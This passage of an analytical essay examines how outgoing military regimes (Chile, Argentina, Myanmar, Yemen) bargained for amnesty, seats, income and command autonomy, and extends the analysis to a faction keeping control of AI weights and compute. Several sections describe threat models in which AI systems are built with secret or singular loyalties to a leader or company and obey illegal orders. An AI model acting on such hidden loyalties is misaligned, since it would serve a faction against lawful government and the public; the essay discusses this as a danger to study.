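# Reserved control over AI systems as a price for leaving power

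## What outgoing rulers ask for, and what militaries have kept

In an exit bargain, the rulers of a state give up power in return for guarantees about their treatment afterwards. Military governments in South America made several such bargains between 1979 and 1990. Some negotiated the terms with civilian parties, and others wrote them into law before leaving. The guarantees included amnesties, senate seats and a protected income. In several countries, the armed forces also continued to run much of their own affairs under elected presidents.

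The exit price is what an outgoing faction must receive or keep before it will leave without a fight. The faction may be a ruler and his circle, a military command or, in principle, the leaders of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer who have come to hold public power in practice. The successor government is the authority that takes over and has to live with the terms. Nobody has yet struck such a bargain over AI systems, so any account of what a faction that controls them would demand, and how dangerous it would be to agree, relies on inference. The closest evidence concerns generals leaving power.

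### Why a ruler who could stay might leave

Holding on to power by force is risky, because soldiers, police and officials have to carry out the orders and may stop. General Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since a coup in 1973, called a plebiscite in 1988 on eight more years in office and won only 43 per cent of the vote. He still commanded the army, but people inside the military and on the civilian right had expected a fair contest and would not have tolerated any disruption of it, as Ormsby (1998) recounts in *Chile*. Pinochet handed over the presidency in 1990.

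Whole armies can come to the same judgement. Pion-Berlin (1992), in *Military Autonomy and Emerging Democracies in South America*, describes officers for whom governing had become a professional disaster. By the time they handed over power, the armies of Argentina, Peru and Uruguay had lost much of their public standing and unity because of failed policies and repression. Many officers wanted to leave politics to save the army.

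Let S be what the faction expects from staying by force, after allowing for the chance of defeat and the damage to its own ranks. Let L be what it expects if it leaves with no guarantees. The exit price is then S − L, and if that is negative, the faction will leave without guarantees. The other side will grant the guarantees if a fight, or more years of the old government, would be worse for it than granting them. This model is crude because it treats a divided junta as one person and assumes that the faction believes the guarantees, even though their makers may later have strong reasons to break them (the commitment problem). But it does distinguish a price that is high because the faction dreads what comes after from one that is high because the faction is strong enough to refuse.

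The South American cases suggest that the military's strength mattered a great deal. Pion-Berlin rated how far the armed forces of five countries kept control of their own decisions after the return to elected government. He rated Brazil and Chile high, Uruguay and Peru in the middle, and Argentina low. Brazil's generals had presided over years of rapid growth and managed their own departure. Argentina's junta had failed even by the economic measures it chose for itself, then lost the Malvinas (Falklands) war and with it all power to set the pace or terms of the transition. Pion-Berlin also rated how well the armed forces escaped prosecution for past abuses, and put Argentina's in the middle and the other four high. Argentina's military at first had to face civilian prosecution and only later got the courts' decisions overturned, though its officers had as good a reason as anyone to want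 protection from the start. We cannot separate the causes with five countries, since economic record, military unity and control of the transition tended to go together, but the ordering is what one would expect if factions keep more when they could still do more by force.

Ecuador, which returned to civilian rule in 1979, is another example. Its military government had been reformist and fairly mild, and had benefited from newly found oil. According to Quibell's *Civil-Military Relations in Ecuador* (2002), it therefore kept enough bargaining power to negotiate a withdrawal that guaranteed the armed forces a broad role in the new civilian government.

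### From fears to demands

Outgoing rulers most obviously fear prosecution. According to Pion-Berlin, armies fought the courts so hard to protect the institution as well as individuals. Officers believed that indicting even a handful of them would implicate others along the chain of command and drag down the whole military. They also regarded their campaigns against insurgents as honourable, so they saw a trial as an insult as well as a threat. They therefore demanded amnesty. In Uruguay, military pressure secured one for officers of every rank, and an intimidated public ratified it two years later. In Brazil and Chile, the armed forces imposed their own amnesties.

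A ruler may also fear for his own money, but the better-documented South American demands concern the income of the army as an institution. Chile went furthest in this. Valenzuela (1990), in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, reports that the departing government left the armed forces an automatic income from copper sales, which could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms. Elsewhere armies owned companies, such as Argentina's Fabricaciones Militares, a state-subsidised conglomerate with thirteen industrial complexes whose products included armoured vehicles and submarines. Pion-Berlin found that armies tended to keep arms industries that covered their costs, while governments short of money took over or sold those that depended on subsidies.

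Outgoing rulers also ask for influence. Pinochet's constitution reserved nine senate seats for appointed members, and his government made sure all nine were filled before the handover. It also designed an electoral law that favoured the right, whose main alliance won 42 per cent of the contested senate seats with about a third of the vote. The nine appointees gave the right a senate majority. Military commanders and the head of the national police together held four of the eight places on a National Security Council that could demand information from any state official.

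Rulers may want influence for its own sake, but it is also insurance. A senate majority that can block any change to the constitution protects an amnesty and a copper income better than a promise would. In an August 1989 speech, Pinochet listed the policies that civilians would have to follow to respect the "spirit" of the constitution, including leaving the 1978 amnesty law alone. Because some demands protect others, it is hard to value each one separately.

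### Prerogatives, reserved domains and tutelary powers

Alain Rouquié warned in *Demilitarization and the Institutionalization of Military-Dominated Polities in Latin America* that the retreat of the armed forces does not necessarily lead to pluralist government. Scholars of the region mostly call what an army keeps after such a retreat a military prerogative, a term from the political scientist Alfred Stepan. Littlefield and Block (2023), in *Identity, Conflict and Discourse*, quote his definition of a prerogative as an area in which the military has "an acquired right or privilege, formal or informal" to control its internal governance, to play a role elsewhere in the state, or to structure relations between the state and society. They add that a prerogative is latent power, which exists whether or not officers use it. A government may give way to it without anyone issuing an order. Officers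 do occasionally use it, as in April 2018, when the commander of Brazil's army posted an apparent threat on Twitter, warning the supreme court against releasing the former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva from prison and so allowing him to run again.

Stepan counted eleven military prerogatives, which Bruneau and Tollefson (2014) set out in a table in *Civil–Military Relations in Brazil*. They cover a constitutionally independent role in politics, cabinet posts for serving officers, intelligence, policing, promotions, state enterprises and the legal system. Ormsby rates a prerogative high where the military has more control of an area than civilians do, low where civilians control it, and moderate where both have influence. He rates Chile in 1988 high on all eleven. This is hardly surprising, since the military still governed the country, but it shows how much the generals controlled when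 they began to think about leaving.

But adding up prerogatives can mislead. Quibell reports an objection by Samuel Fitch, another scholar of Latin American militaries, that the method gives each item the same weight. Serving officers with votes on a national security council weaken civilian control more than a defence minister who is not a civilian. Adding up concessions over AI can mislead in the same way.

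Valenzuela's two terms are narrower and cover only arrangements that are incompatible with a settled democracy. A reserved domain is a specific area of policy, or an institution, that elected officials want to control but cannot. A tutelary power is a general right to oversee the government, claimed by unelected people, with no clear limit on what they may object to. Chile had both. Military policy was a reserved domain, and the 1980 constitution left room for tutelage because it said the armed forces "guarantee the institutional order of the Republic" without explaining how.

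Many healthy democracies put some decisions out of reach of elected politicians. Valenzuela's example is the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States. Political actors who represent some part of the public can agree to insulate a policy area in this way. A reserved domain differs in that it comes from people who have privileged access to state power but do not answer to voters, and it lasts because elected governments fear a return to authoritarian rule if they interfere with it. Valenzuela argues that neither reserved domains nor tutelary powers could survive for long without that threat.

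He also gives the main reason to worry about the guarantees that outgoing rulers ask for. Guarantees that ease a country's transition to an elected government can obstruct the second transition it has to make, to a democracy in which that government really governs.

### An army that guards itself and an army that overrules

A military can govern itself without holding a veto over the government. Pion-Berlin separates institutional autonomy, by which an army keeps outsiders away from its professional affairs, from political autonomy, by which it resists civilian control and makes decisions that belong to the government. He describes the first as defensive in purpose and the second as offensive. An army can train its cadets and promote its captains as it sees fit and still live under civilian control, but not if it also decides when to break a strike.

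His evidence comes from twelve areas of decision, which he arranged from the purely professional to the openly political. Armies fought hardest to keep control of the most professional areas. Even in Argentina, where they had lost most, they kept control of junior promotions, military education and doctrine, while the government cut military personnel by 49 per cent between 1983 and 1987. In most of the countries, civilians gained more control over budgets and the organisation of defence ministries. But armies were much stronger than the general pattern would predict in two areas at the political end of the scale, human rights trials and internal security, which officers, unlike civilians, saw as professional matters.

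So the two sides also fight over the boundary itself, which Pion-Berlin describes as a line in sand. I expect this problem to be worse with AI, because a faction could present its control of a model as a purely technical matter, like an army's curriculum, even while ministries depended on that model for their daily work.

### What command autonomy consists of

Command autonomy is a military's power to choose its commanders, direct its forces and run its affairs without the elected government's consent. It has four main parts.

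Control over appointments matters most, because whoever can dismiss a commander can usually get the other powers too. Valenzuela calls the power to appoint and remove commanders the most fundamental element of the army's subordination to the president. Chile's president lacked it, since the constitution let Pinochet stay on as army commander for eight years after the handover. Elsewhere in the region, Argentina's president could reject the military's nominees for senior posts and propose his own, Uruguay's chose between two candidates for each top post, and Brazil's approved names that the armed forces had already selected.

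Some militaries have also kept control over their money. An army whose income arrives automatically does not have to please a legislature. Chile's elected officials could not decide how the armed forces spent their budget or which weapons they bought. In Argentina, by contrast, defence spending fell by 40 per cent between 1983 and 1986, despite the objections of many officers.

Deployment means deciding when and against whom the force acts. Brazil's 1988 constitution required the military to get the government's authorisation before acting to maintain law and order, but in practice the armed forces authorised themselves to curb land reform and crush strikes. The amount of military activity is a poor guide to who makes these decisions. In Peru, the army had sweeping emergency powers in more than a dozen provinces during the war against the Shining Path guerrillas, but elected governments had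 delegated those powers, and most officers took on the task reluctantly.

Finally, armies claimed that abuses committed while fighting insurgents were acts of war that only military judges could consider. Pion-Berlin thought the failure to try officers was perhaps the most serious obstacle to full democracy, because it made future repression less risky.

Command autonomy protects the other things a departing general might ask for. An amnesty depends on other people keeping a promise, but a general who still commands the army can threaten anyone who tries to take away the amnesty, the senate seats or the copper money.

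### The counterparts in AI

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the file containing them and enough computers can run the model. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. The weights roughly determine what a system can do, while how many copies of it can run depends on compute. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system, if such systems were as efficient as the human brain by then. That estimate is speculative, but it explains why a faction would want to keep data centres as well as the weights.

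| What rulers and armies have kept | The fear behind it | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Prosecution | Immunity for acts carried out with AI systems |
| Reserved seats in a senate or security council | Loss of influence | Seats on bodies that oversee AI |
| Military businesses and protected income | Loss of wealth | Equity in AI companies |
| Command autonomy | Loss of the means to enforce everything else | Control of model weights and compute |

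The bottom row describes reserved AI control, in which an outgoing faction keeps the power to run, change or withhold AI systems independently of the successor government. Immunity, seats and shares are legal entitlements, and they would work in much the same way whether the person leaving was a general or a chief executive. The analogy is weakest for reserved AI control, because an army is made up of many people who can refuse an order, while a model is a file that someone can copy. The table does not settle whether these differences make reserved AI control more dangerous than a self-governing army, so that needs a separate argument.

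### Who might be leaving

Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage one. Its short scenarios show how each could end up with something to bargain over later, although the study is about taking power and does not discuss exit deals.

The first case is an autocrat whose police and army run on AI. In the study's military scenario, a government under pressure from a foreign rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out his illegal orders. If he later faces economic collapse or a revolt he would rather not put down, he is in Pinochet's position, except that he needs fewer people to carry out his orders.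 In the earlier notation, his S is higher, and he would ask for more in return for leaving.

An elected executive might instead automate the state and then lose power. Forethought imagines a popular president who puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and insists that they give priority to his directives, with only minimal checks for legality. This is singular loyalty, in which an AI system is openly built to obey one person or small group above the law. When his term ends or voters remove him, his successor takes over ministries staffed by software that still obeys the former president. In Chile, Pinochet's government barred its successor from appointing any but the top officials, which in effect gave tenure to every civil servant it had left in place. That precedent is milder because the new president could at least hope to persuade the civil servants.

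The leaders of an AI company are a harder case. Forethought describes a scenario in which a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to obey any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. The system would then comply if the managers told it to build secret loyalties, concealed dispositions to serve someone other than the apparent operator, into the next generation of models. If public bodies come to depend on such a company, its leaders may exercise public power without having held public office. Pressing them to hand over control would be quite unlike asking a general to resign, because they have no term that expires and no post from which a president can dismiss them. They also have lawful property rights in their shares, as the company does in its data centres and much of what it has developed. A founder could therefore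 keep her shares under existing law, without the legal exception a general would need to keep his command.

That makes some of what company leaders would ask for ordinary, such as fair compensation for assets the state takes over. It also makes dangerous concessions harder to recognize, because they can look like respect for ownership. Under Valenzuela's test, there is no reserved domain if the company keeps its model because the courts uphold its title and a legislature could change the terms. There is one, regardless of who owns the company's shares, if it keeps the model because its leaders could shut down systems the treasury or the army depends on and ministers are afraid to find out whether they would.

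## Why written guarantees are not enough for an outgoing ruler

An outgoing faction has reason to keep some means of threatening its successor, because promises to people who have given up power are hard to enforce. An opposition that wants a ruler gone has good reason to offer him safety and an income, but after he leaves it would gain by putting him on trial and keeping the money. A ruler who foresees this will not believe the offer. Because of this commitment problem, he may stay even though both sides would have preferred the deal.

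Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, use the weakness of such guarantees to explain why Muammar Gaddafi of Libya ignored repeated invitations to step down and seek asylum before his enemies killed him in 2011. They argue that democracy can make the problem worse because it may bring to power politicians who took no part in the negotiations and feel even less bound by the result. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know about Democratization after Twenty Years?*, wrote of departing dictators, "Much of their bargaining power disappears the minute they leave office." She acknowledged that legal guarantees had seemed very important at the time and may well have hastened some transitions, but some later lapsed or broke down.

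Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, modelled the problem formally. No court will enforce a political pact, so a ruler who expects his successors to punish him has no reason to trust one and will not leave peacefully. Asylum abroad helps somewhat, but the host country may have its own reasons to withdraw protection. Sutter thought that military governments could avoid this problem because they can still intervene after handing over power, and can use that ability to make civilians honour the deal.

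On this view, a general who keeps his army needs no other guarantee. More recent work suggests that he does.

### Cutting the old elite down to its coup value

*A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois 2026) models the handover as a game between a military government and an opposition. The central quantity is the military's coup value, which is what it can expect from trying to retake power by force, given the risk of failure and the losses the attempt would bring.

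In each period, control of the government yields a fixed amount of money and policy benefits, which they set at 1. While the military rules, it keeps everything. But it also runs a risk in each period of a revolution that would finish it as a political force and leave a smaller total for the winners. Let q be the military's chance of surviving each period, and let δ, a number below 1, be the weight it puts on next period's income compared with this period's. Then staying in power is worth

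V = q / (1 − δq).

Now suppose the military hands over everything. The opposition controls all the income and offers the military a share in each period, and the military either accepts or attempts a coup. The coup succeeds with probability pq, where p is below 1 because officers who have left the ministries find it harder to organise and the new government finds it easier to resist them. If the coup succeeds, the military takes all of the current period's income and returns to power from the next period on, which is worth 1 + δV in total. If it fails, the military gets nothing. The expected value of a coup is therefore pq(1 + δV), which equals pV because V = q(1 + δV).

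An opposition that can work this out will pay the military just enough to make a coup not worth trying. The military can then expect pV if it leaves and V if it stays, so it stays, even if p is only slightly below 1 and a deal could spare both sides a destructive revolution. The threat of a coup keeps the generals from losing everything after they leave, but it doesn't give them a reason to leave.

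Fearon and Francois think that Sutter missed this because he assumed that a new government either keeps the whole bargain or breaks all of it. The officers' threat to intervene is credible if the government breaks the whole bargain at once. But a government can also break it a little at a time, stopping each time just before the point at which the officers would act. If Sutter had allowed for that, they argue, his generals would have refused to leave as well.

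The result is stark partly because this first version of the model gives ruling only one drawback, the risk of revolution. Real officers often have other reasons to give up power, such as the wish to keep the army united, which Pion-Berlin described in South America. Geddes thinks this wish is typical of military governments. She adds that officers can usually return to the barracks with their careers intact, and that nervous transitional governments often raise their pay and budgets. She found that military regimes since 1946 lasted about 9 years on average, compared with about 15 for regimes built around one man and almost 23 for single-party regimes.

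Geddes's account helps explain cases like Argentina, where the officers left with very little. Staying in power (S) was worth little to them and life afterwards (L) looked bearable, so their exit price, S − L, was low. The commitment problem matters most for people who lose everything when they lose office. Geddes describes the inner circle of a personal dictatorship this way because its members live off state posts and have no independent base.

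### A veto on paper

Many rulers write a constitution before they leave power. Fearon and Francois report that, by Albertus and Menaldo's coding, 39 of the 80 transitions to democracy since 1945 took place under a constitution that the old regime had written. Such a constitution can reserve seats for the old elite and let them block amendments. But a new government can declare it void on the grounds that an illegitimate regime imposed it. If only fear of a coup prevents this, the constitution adds nothing to the coup value, and the government can ignore as much of the document as the officers will tolerate.

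Myanmar's generals tried this kind of protection. Their 2008 constitution gave the military 25 per cent of the seats in parliament and required more than 75 per cent support for any amendment, which in practice gave the officers a veto. It left them in charge of the ministries of Defence, Home Affairs and Border Affairs. It also barred anyone with close foreign relatives from the presidency, which ruled out Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader of the opposition National League for Democracy (NLD), whose children are British citizens.

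Myanmar's National League for Democracy (NLD) won three-quarters of the elected seats in 2015. On the advice of a lawyer named Ko Ni, it then created a post above the president, called State Counsellor, and gave it to Aung San Suu Kyi. The military's leaders objected that this was unconstitutional and signaled that a coup was possible, but they tolerated it. Fearon and Francois see this as the kind of offer their model describes. The NLD took away something the constitution had promised the generals, and judged correctly that they would not fight over it.

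The military's written veto did have some effect. In January 2020, the NLD proposed 114 amendments to reduce the military's role, and the military's bloc in parliament defeated all of them. The NLD could have called a referendum on a new constitution instead, but never did. Fear seems a better explanation for this than respect for the rules. Ko Ni had been talking about such a referendum when an assassin killed him at Yangon airport in January 2017, and many people in Myanmar took the killing as a warning. Politicians and journalists openly debated how far the government could push before the army responded.

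### Keeping hold of the income

Fearon and Francois then change one feature of the model. The military keeps direct control of a share of the income, α, by continuing to staff the offices and run the businesses that produce it, instead of handing over all the income and waiting for the opposition to pay the military. The opposition controls the rest. Either side can give some of its share to the other, but neither can take the other's share without risking a violent breakdown. Parliament may pass a law claiming the military's share, but the law has no effect unless the officers give way.

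This shifts the decision to start a conflict from the military to the opposition. When the opposition controlled everything, it could pay the military less, and the military had to decide whether the loss was worth a coup. Now the military keeps collecting its share unless the opposition decides that taking it is worth a conflict.

Some invented numbers, which are not from Fearon and Francois, show how much this matters. Suppose that staying in power is worth 60 to a faction, and that the opposition offers a written deal worth 65. If the faction leaves and the new government breaks the deal, the faction can attempt a coup with a 0.5 chance of winning back the 60, at a cost of 15 whether it wins or loses. Its coup value is

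0.5 × 60 − 15 = 15.

The new government can therefore cut the promised 65 to about 15 without provoking a coup. The faction expects this and compares 15 with 60, so it stays in power. In the earlier notation, S is 60 and L is 15, so the exit price is 45. A written promise covers none of that 45 if the faction expects the government to break it.

Now suppose that the faction leaves with direct control of an income stream worth 65. The new government could try to seize the stream, with a 0.6 chance of success and at a cost of 40. Its expected gain is

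0.6 × 65 − 40 = −1.

The successor would lose slightly by attacking, so it leaves the stream alone. The faction can count on 65, which is better than 60, so it gives up power. The two deals have the same face value, but the second works because the successor would have to attack to cut the stream. The margin is thin, since a 0.62 chance of success would make the attack worthwhile.

The costs of 15 and 40 are additions to the published model. Fearon and Francois assume for simplicity that fighting a coup has no cost. In their version, the opposition therefore holds back because a breakdown could return the country to dictatorship, which carries a continuing risk of revolution.

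The possible AI concessions differ in the same way. Immunity, seats on oversight bodies and shares in a company are closer to the written deal, because a successor that controls the courts and the legislature can gradually weaken them. Control of model weights and compute is closer to the income stream that the faction holds itself. A faction that distrusts its successor therefore has a reason to ask for that control even if the other three concessions look generous. But such a concession is believable because the successor cannot easily take it back, and for the same reason it would be a reserved domain in Valenzuela's sense.

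### When such a deal is possible

The military cannot expect its strength to collapse at the handover or soon after it. Let β be the fraction of the government's income that would survive a revolution, and let ρ be the chance, in each period after the handover, that the military remains able to attempt a coup in the next. In a rearranged form, the two conditions that Fearon and Francois derive are

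p ≥ 1 / [1 + δ(1 − q)(1 − β)/(1 − δ)]

and

ρ ≥ 1 − (1 − q)/(δq),

with zero as the minimum for ρ if the second expression is negative.

Suppose, for example, that δ is 0.9, the risk of revolution is 10 per cent in each period, and a revolution would destroy half of the income. Then p must be at least 0.69, which means that a coup right after the handover must be at least 69 per cent as likely to succeed as the military was to survive a period in office. The chance that the military's coup threat disappears can be at most about 12 per cent per period. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed numbers, but a military that expects to become harmless quickly will not take the deal.

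A deal is easier to reach when a revolution would be more destructive, because the opposition has more to fear. The military would lose everything in any revolution, but the opposition is less willing to risk a breakdown of the deal if that could bring back dictatorship and then a ruinous revolution. The military can therefore safely keep more.

The military also writes the terms in this model, and it keeps the largest share that the opposition will accept. A faction that can set the terms may therefore leave with a good deal more than the minimum it needs to give up power, if the other side is desperate to avoid a fight.

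Foreign governments can help by offering aid and investment for as long as the country stays democratic, but only if the military has its own share of the government's income. If the opposition controls all of that income, it keeps all the gains from the aid. What the military would get from a coup also stays the same, because the aid would stop after one, so the generals have no more reason to leave than before. With its own share, the military gains from the aid too, and more aid can make a deal possible where the military would otherwise have stayed.

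### What Myanmar's generals held

On Fearon and Francois's account, the Myanmar military relied on three sources of income and influence that the NLD could not take by passing laws. The military initially controlled, through the Home Affairs ministry, the department that ran daily administration down to the township level, so it could obstruct policies it disliked. Businesses connected to the army controlled much of the jade trade in the contested north-east. The campaign group Global Witness valued jade production in 2014 at $31 billion, about half of the country's official GDP, though that estimate may be too high. The generals' families and friends ran conglomerates that foreign investors needed as partners. Sean Turnell, an economic adviser to the NLD government, guessed that these conglomerates controlled perhaps a fifth of the economy.

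These holdings survived five years of NLD government. As the model would suggest, foreign aid and investment also rose sharply after the NLD took part in by-elections in 2012 and other countries began to lift sanctions. Companies linked to the military were well placed to benefit.

But the arrangement protected the NLD much less than it protected the generals. In November 2020, the NLD won more than 80 per cent of the vote, including in areas where many voters were soldiers. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the army arrested Aung San Suu Kyi and seized power. Fearon and Francois extend their model to allow for this: a military that is warned it will soon lose the power to stage a coup will attempt one while it still can. They think the election was such a warning, but acknowledge that nobody outside the army knows its full reasoning. The civil war that followed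 the coup was still going on in January 2026.

Myanmar only illustrates the model, because the model was built to explain what happened there. The case does show that direct control can hold off an elected government for several years, but we can't infer from it how often written guarantees alone would have been enough.

### The evidence that constitutions protect dictators

Albertus and Menaldo have much broader evidence, which points towards a more hopeful view of written guarantees. They studied 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and recorded whether the last leader before each one went into exile, went to prison or died by violence within a year of leaving office. They compared democracies that kept a constitution created under dictatorship with those that wrote a new one or went back to an earlier democratic one.

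Of the 54 leaders whose successors kept such a constitution, 5 suffered one of these punishments, or about 9 per cent, and none of the 5 died. Among the other 59 leaders, 14 were punished, or about 24 per cent. In a simple regression, an inherited constitution lowered the probability of punishment by 15 percentage points. The estimate rose to 19 points with controls for wars and international crises. The result also held when caretaker leaders were left out, and when every dictator who had held power in the year before the transition was counted.

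Strong dictators may be better both at imposing constitutions and at avoiding punishment, in which case the constitution might do nothing by itself. Albertus and Menaldo try to address this with two instrumental variables. An instrumental variable changes the chance of inheriting a constitution but affects the dictator's fate in no other way. Their first was how long the country had existed as an organised state, on the theory that older states have the administrative capacity to carry out a managed transition. Their second was whether the dictatorship had a legislature with real power over the executive, which would make it easier to organise and control a constituent assembly.

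The age of the state and an effective legislature both predicted inherited constitutions fairly well. Moving from the lowest to the highest score for the age of the state raised the probability of an inherited constitution by 65 percentage points, and an effective legislature raised it by 21. An inherited constitution still reduced punishment when the analysis used only the differences in constitutions that these two factors could explain.

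These results are less convincing than the simple comparison might suggest. Old states with working legislatures may also have more independent courts, or politicians less inclined to take revenge, and either could protect a fallen ruler whatever the constitution said. Albertus and Menaldo reply that some powerful dictators without a constitution of their own, such as Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, were still punished, while weak leaders like B. J. Habibie in Indonesia kept one and went free. These examples address the concern about the strength of individual leaders better than the one about courts. Their statistical test of the two instruments would also not detect a flaw shared by both.

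The estimates are also implausibly large. In the regressions restricted to longer-serving dictators, the estimated effect is greater than 1, which would mean that a constitution lowers the chance of punishment by more than 100 percentage points. The direction of the effect may well be right, but the 15 to 19 points from the simpler regressions are a better guide to its size.

Another difficulty is that any constitution created under a dictatorship counts as inherited, no matter who wrote it or whether it protects anyone. The 54 cases therefore include Belgium, where the prime minister left office in 1894, and Italy, where the constitution in force in 1919 dated from 1848. Neither country's outgoing prime minister was bargaining to stay out of prison. Such cases make inherited constitutions look safer, although the group without inherited constitutions has some too, including William Gladstone,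 who left office in Britain in 1885. The data also follow each leader for only a year, so a trial that began two years after the handover would not count as punishment.

### How a document might help

Albertus and Menaldo also looked for ways these constitutions could protect the old elite, using data on democracies since the Second World War. Democracies with an inherited constitution were 22 percentage points more likely to use proportional representation, which helps a minority party win enough seats to obstruct a prosecution. In Bulgaria, the former communists held only 44 per cent of parliamentary seats but pressed the government into dropping corruption charges against Andrey Lukanov, a former communist prime minister. Democracies with an inherited constitution were also 15 points more likely to have a right-wing executive and 34 points less likely to elect both the local executive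 and the local council directly, and their armed forces were about a third larger.

The finding on armed forces fits Fearon and Francois's account at least as well as the rival one. If constitutions tend to come with bigger armies, some of the protection attributed to constitutions in the regressions may come from the armies. Albertus and Menaldo control for the type of the previous regime and, in other regressions, for the number of parties just before the transition, but neither variable measures what the military directly controlled afterwards.

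There are four reasons a democracy might keep a constitution it dislikes. Replacing it requires a large coalition, which is hard to assemble. The constitution gives officers and other allies of the former ruler a common signal for when to resist. A government that ignores one law may encourage others to ignore laws it cares about. And former rulers can use their early advantages to gain new ones, for instance by drawing electoral districts in their favour.

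The second reason suggests that the two accounts are partly compatible. A coup needs many officers to act together, which is more likely if they agree on what counts as a breach. A clear clause, such as South Africa's temporary protection of soldiers and civil servants from replacement, could raise the coup value even though no court would dare enforce it. But such a clause only helps a faction that still has force to coordinate. Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia, one of Albertus and Menaldo's cases of an inherited constitution, was in prison within a year of losing power in 2000.

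A strong political party may offer safer protection. Wright and Escribà-Folch (2011), in *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival*, studied dictatorships in 108 countries between 1946 and 2002 and found that those with parties were more likely to become democracies. They argue that a party helps protect the old elite's interests because it can compete for power under the new rules. Such a party depends on voters, so a successor can tolerate it more easily than a private army. It offers less to a faction that expects a heavy defeat, like the one the party of Myanmar's generals suffered in 2020, because a government with a large majority may still change the rules.

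## How military command autonomy worked in Chile and Yemen

Pinochet left the Chilean presidency in March 1990 with written guarantees and remained commander of the army until 10 March 1998. During those eight years, two elected presidents, Patricio Aylwin (1990–94) and Eduardo Frei (1994–2000), learned by trial and error which of their decisions he would fight. Ali Abdullah Saleh, who had ruled Yemen for 33 years, made a looser deal in 2011. He accepted immunity from prosecution while his relatives kept their military commands. Less than three years later, men loyal to him helped a rebel movement take the capital.

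### What Chilean law protected

The constitution gave each service commander a fixed four-year term, which the president could cut short only with the agreement of the National Security Council, where the commanders held half the seats. Pinochet and the other commanders in post in 1990 could stay until 1998. *Subordinación militar al poder civil y "enclaves autoritarios" en Chile* (Martínez Sarrasague, 2008) lists these rules among thirteen "authoritarian enclaves", the usual name for the privileges that the military government wrote into law before it left. The rules worked as intended at least once. In 1994, after a court convicted seventeen police officers in a notorious murder case, Frei asked the head of the national police, General Rodolfo Stange, to resign. Stange refused, as the law allowed, and stayed until 1995.

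Any two members of the Council could convene it, so two commanders could oblige the president to hear their complaints. The military also had supporters in Congress, where four of the nine appointed senators were retired commanders, one from each service and one from the police. Between 1990 and 1994, Congress turned down Aylwin's bills on officers' retirement, the reach of military courts, the pace of human rights investigations and the membership of the Council itself. Gregory Weeks (2001), in *Democratic Institutions and Civil-Military Relations*, attributes this largely to the military's supporters there.

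The armed forces' guaranteed share of copper income paid for new equipment. A 1958 law created the share, and the military government later raised it to 10 per cent of sales. In 1996 it brought in $285 million, about 14 per cent of a military budget of just under $2 billion. The rest came from the ordinary state budget, where the only protection was a rule that military spending could not fall below its 1989 level after inflation.

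### The alert of December 1990

The first confrontation arose from the army's purchase of shares from Pinochet's eldest son. In January 1989 the army had paid him nearly $3 million, in three cheques, for shares in a rifle manufacturer, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Chile Trying to Live With Democracy . . . and Pinochet* (1991). The law barred public officials from doing business with the president's relatives, and in October 1990 the lower house of Congress set up a commission to investigate.

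Pinochet was meanwhile considering a negotiated retirement. On 19 December he sent General Jorge Ballerino, the head of his advisory committee, to see the defence minister, Patricio Rojas. Weeks later interviewed Ballerino, and *The Long Road to Civilian Supremacy over the Military* reports that Rojas ordered Pinochet to resign immediately. Rojas denied having proposed the resignation.

Within hours, Pinochet confined every soldier in the country to barracks, a step armies take before a battle and sometimes before a coup. The government had no warning. His deputy telephoned Rojas to say it was an exercise in "security, readiness and coordination", and Chileans still call it the *ejercicio de enlace*, or liaison exercise. Sixteen days earlier, Argentina's army had seen its fourth revolt in under four years. Nobody knew at the time what Pinochet meant to do, although everyone involved in Santiago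 later denied having feared a coup.

Aylwin agreed to leave Rojas out of the talks. Ballerino settled the matter instead with Enrique Correa, a Socialist minister who put good relations with the army first. A senator from Correa's party helped the commission write a report saying that Pinochet had known of nothing illegal, and the commission did not make Pinochet testify. The file then went to the Council on State Defence, which would decide on charges, and both sides expected it to stay there for years.

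Weeks concludes that the government gave in to every demand. That seems slightly too strong, since Weeks himself reports that Aylwin would not dismiss Rojas, whom the army badly wanted gone. Aylwin also summoned Pinochet to the presidential palace to explain himself, though this had little effect on the general. More importantly, the government had put the case aside without closing it.

### The commandos of May 1993

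On 24 April 1993 the Council on State Defence decided that it had enough evidence to go to court. Pinochet believed that the government had promised in 1990 to bury the affair. When *La Nación*, a newspaper tied to the governing coalition, reported that the case was open again and that serving generals would have to testify, he took the report as a breach of the deal. Martínez Sarrasague instead says the article reported that the government meant to play the case down. In both accounts, Pinochet saw a campaign against him.

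The army also had a more routine grievance. Payments for newly promoted officers, travel permits and arms sales were stuck in the office of Marcos Sánchez, the defence ministry official responsible for the army. Sánchez blamed a small staff and an uncooperative military. Officers thought he was trying to stir up discontent in the ranks to force Pinochet out.

On 28 May, while Aylwin was touring Europe to advertise Chile's stable democracy, the army's generals met at their headquarters across from the presidential palace. About forty commandos stood outside in camouflage, with automatic rifles and bazookas. Their black berets (*boinas*) gave the episode its name, the *boinazo*. The army said the meeting was scheduled, and the government denied there was a crisis.

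Correa and Ballerino negotiated again. They set up a working group under the interior ministry, which had no formal authority over the army, to arrange for officers to testify privately in human rights cases and to speed up pending cases. The following month Jorge Burgos, the interior ministry's representative in the group, replaced Sánchez. Several members of the government visited the judge in the cheque case, and within days he declared it outside his jurisdiction. Aylwin's government again refused to sack Rojas, because the dismissal would have been too visible.

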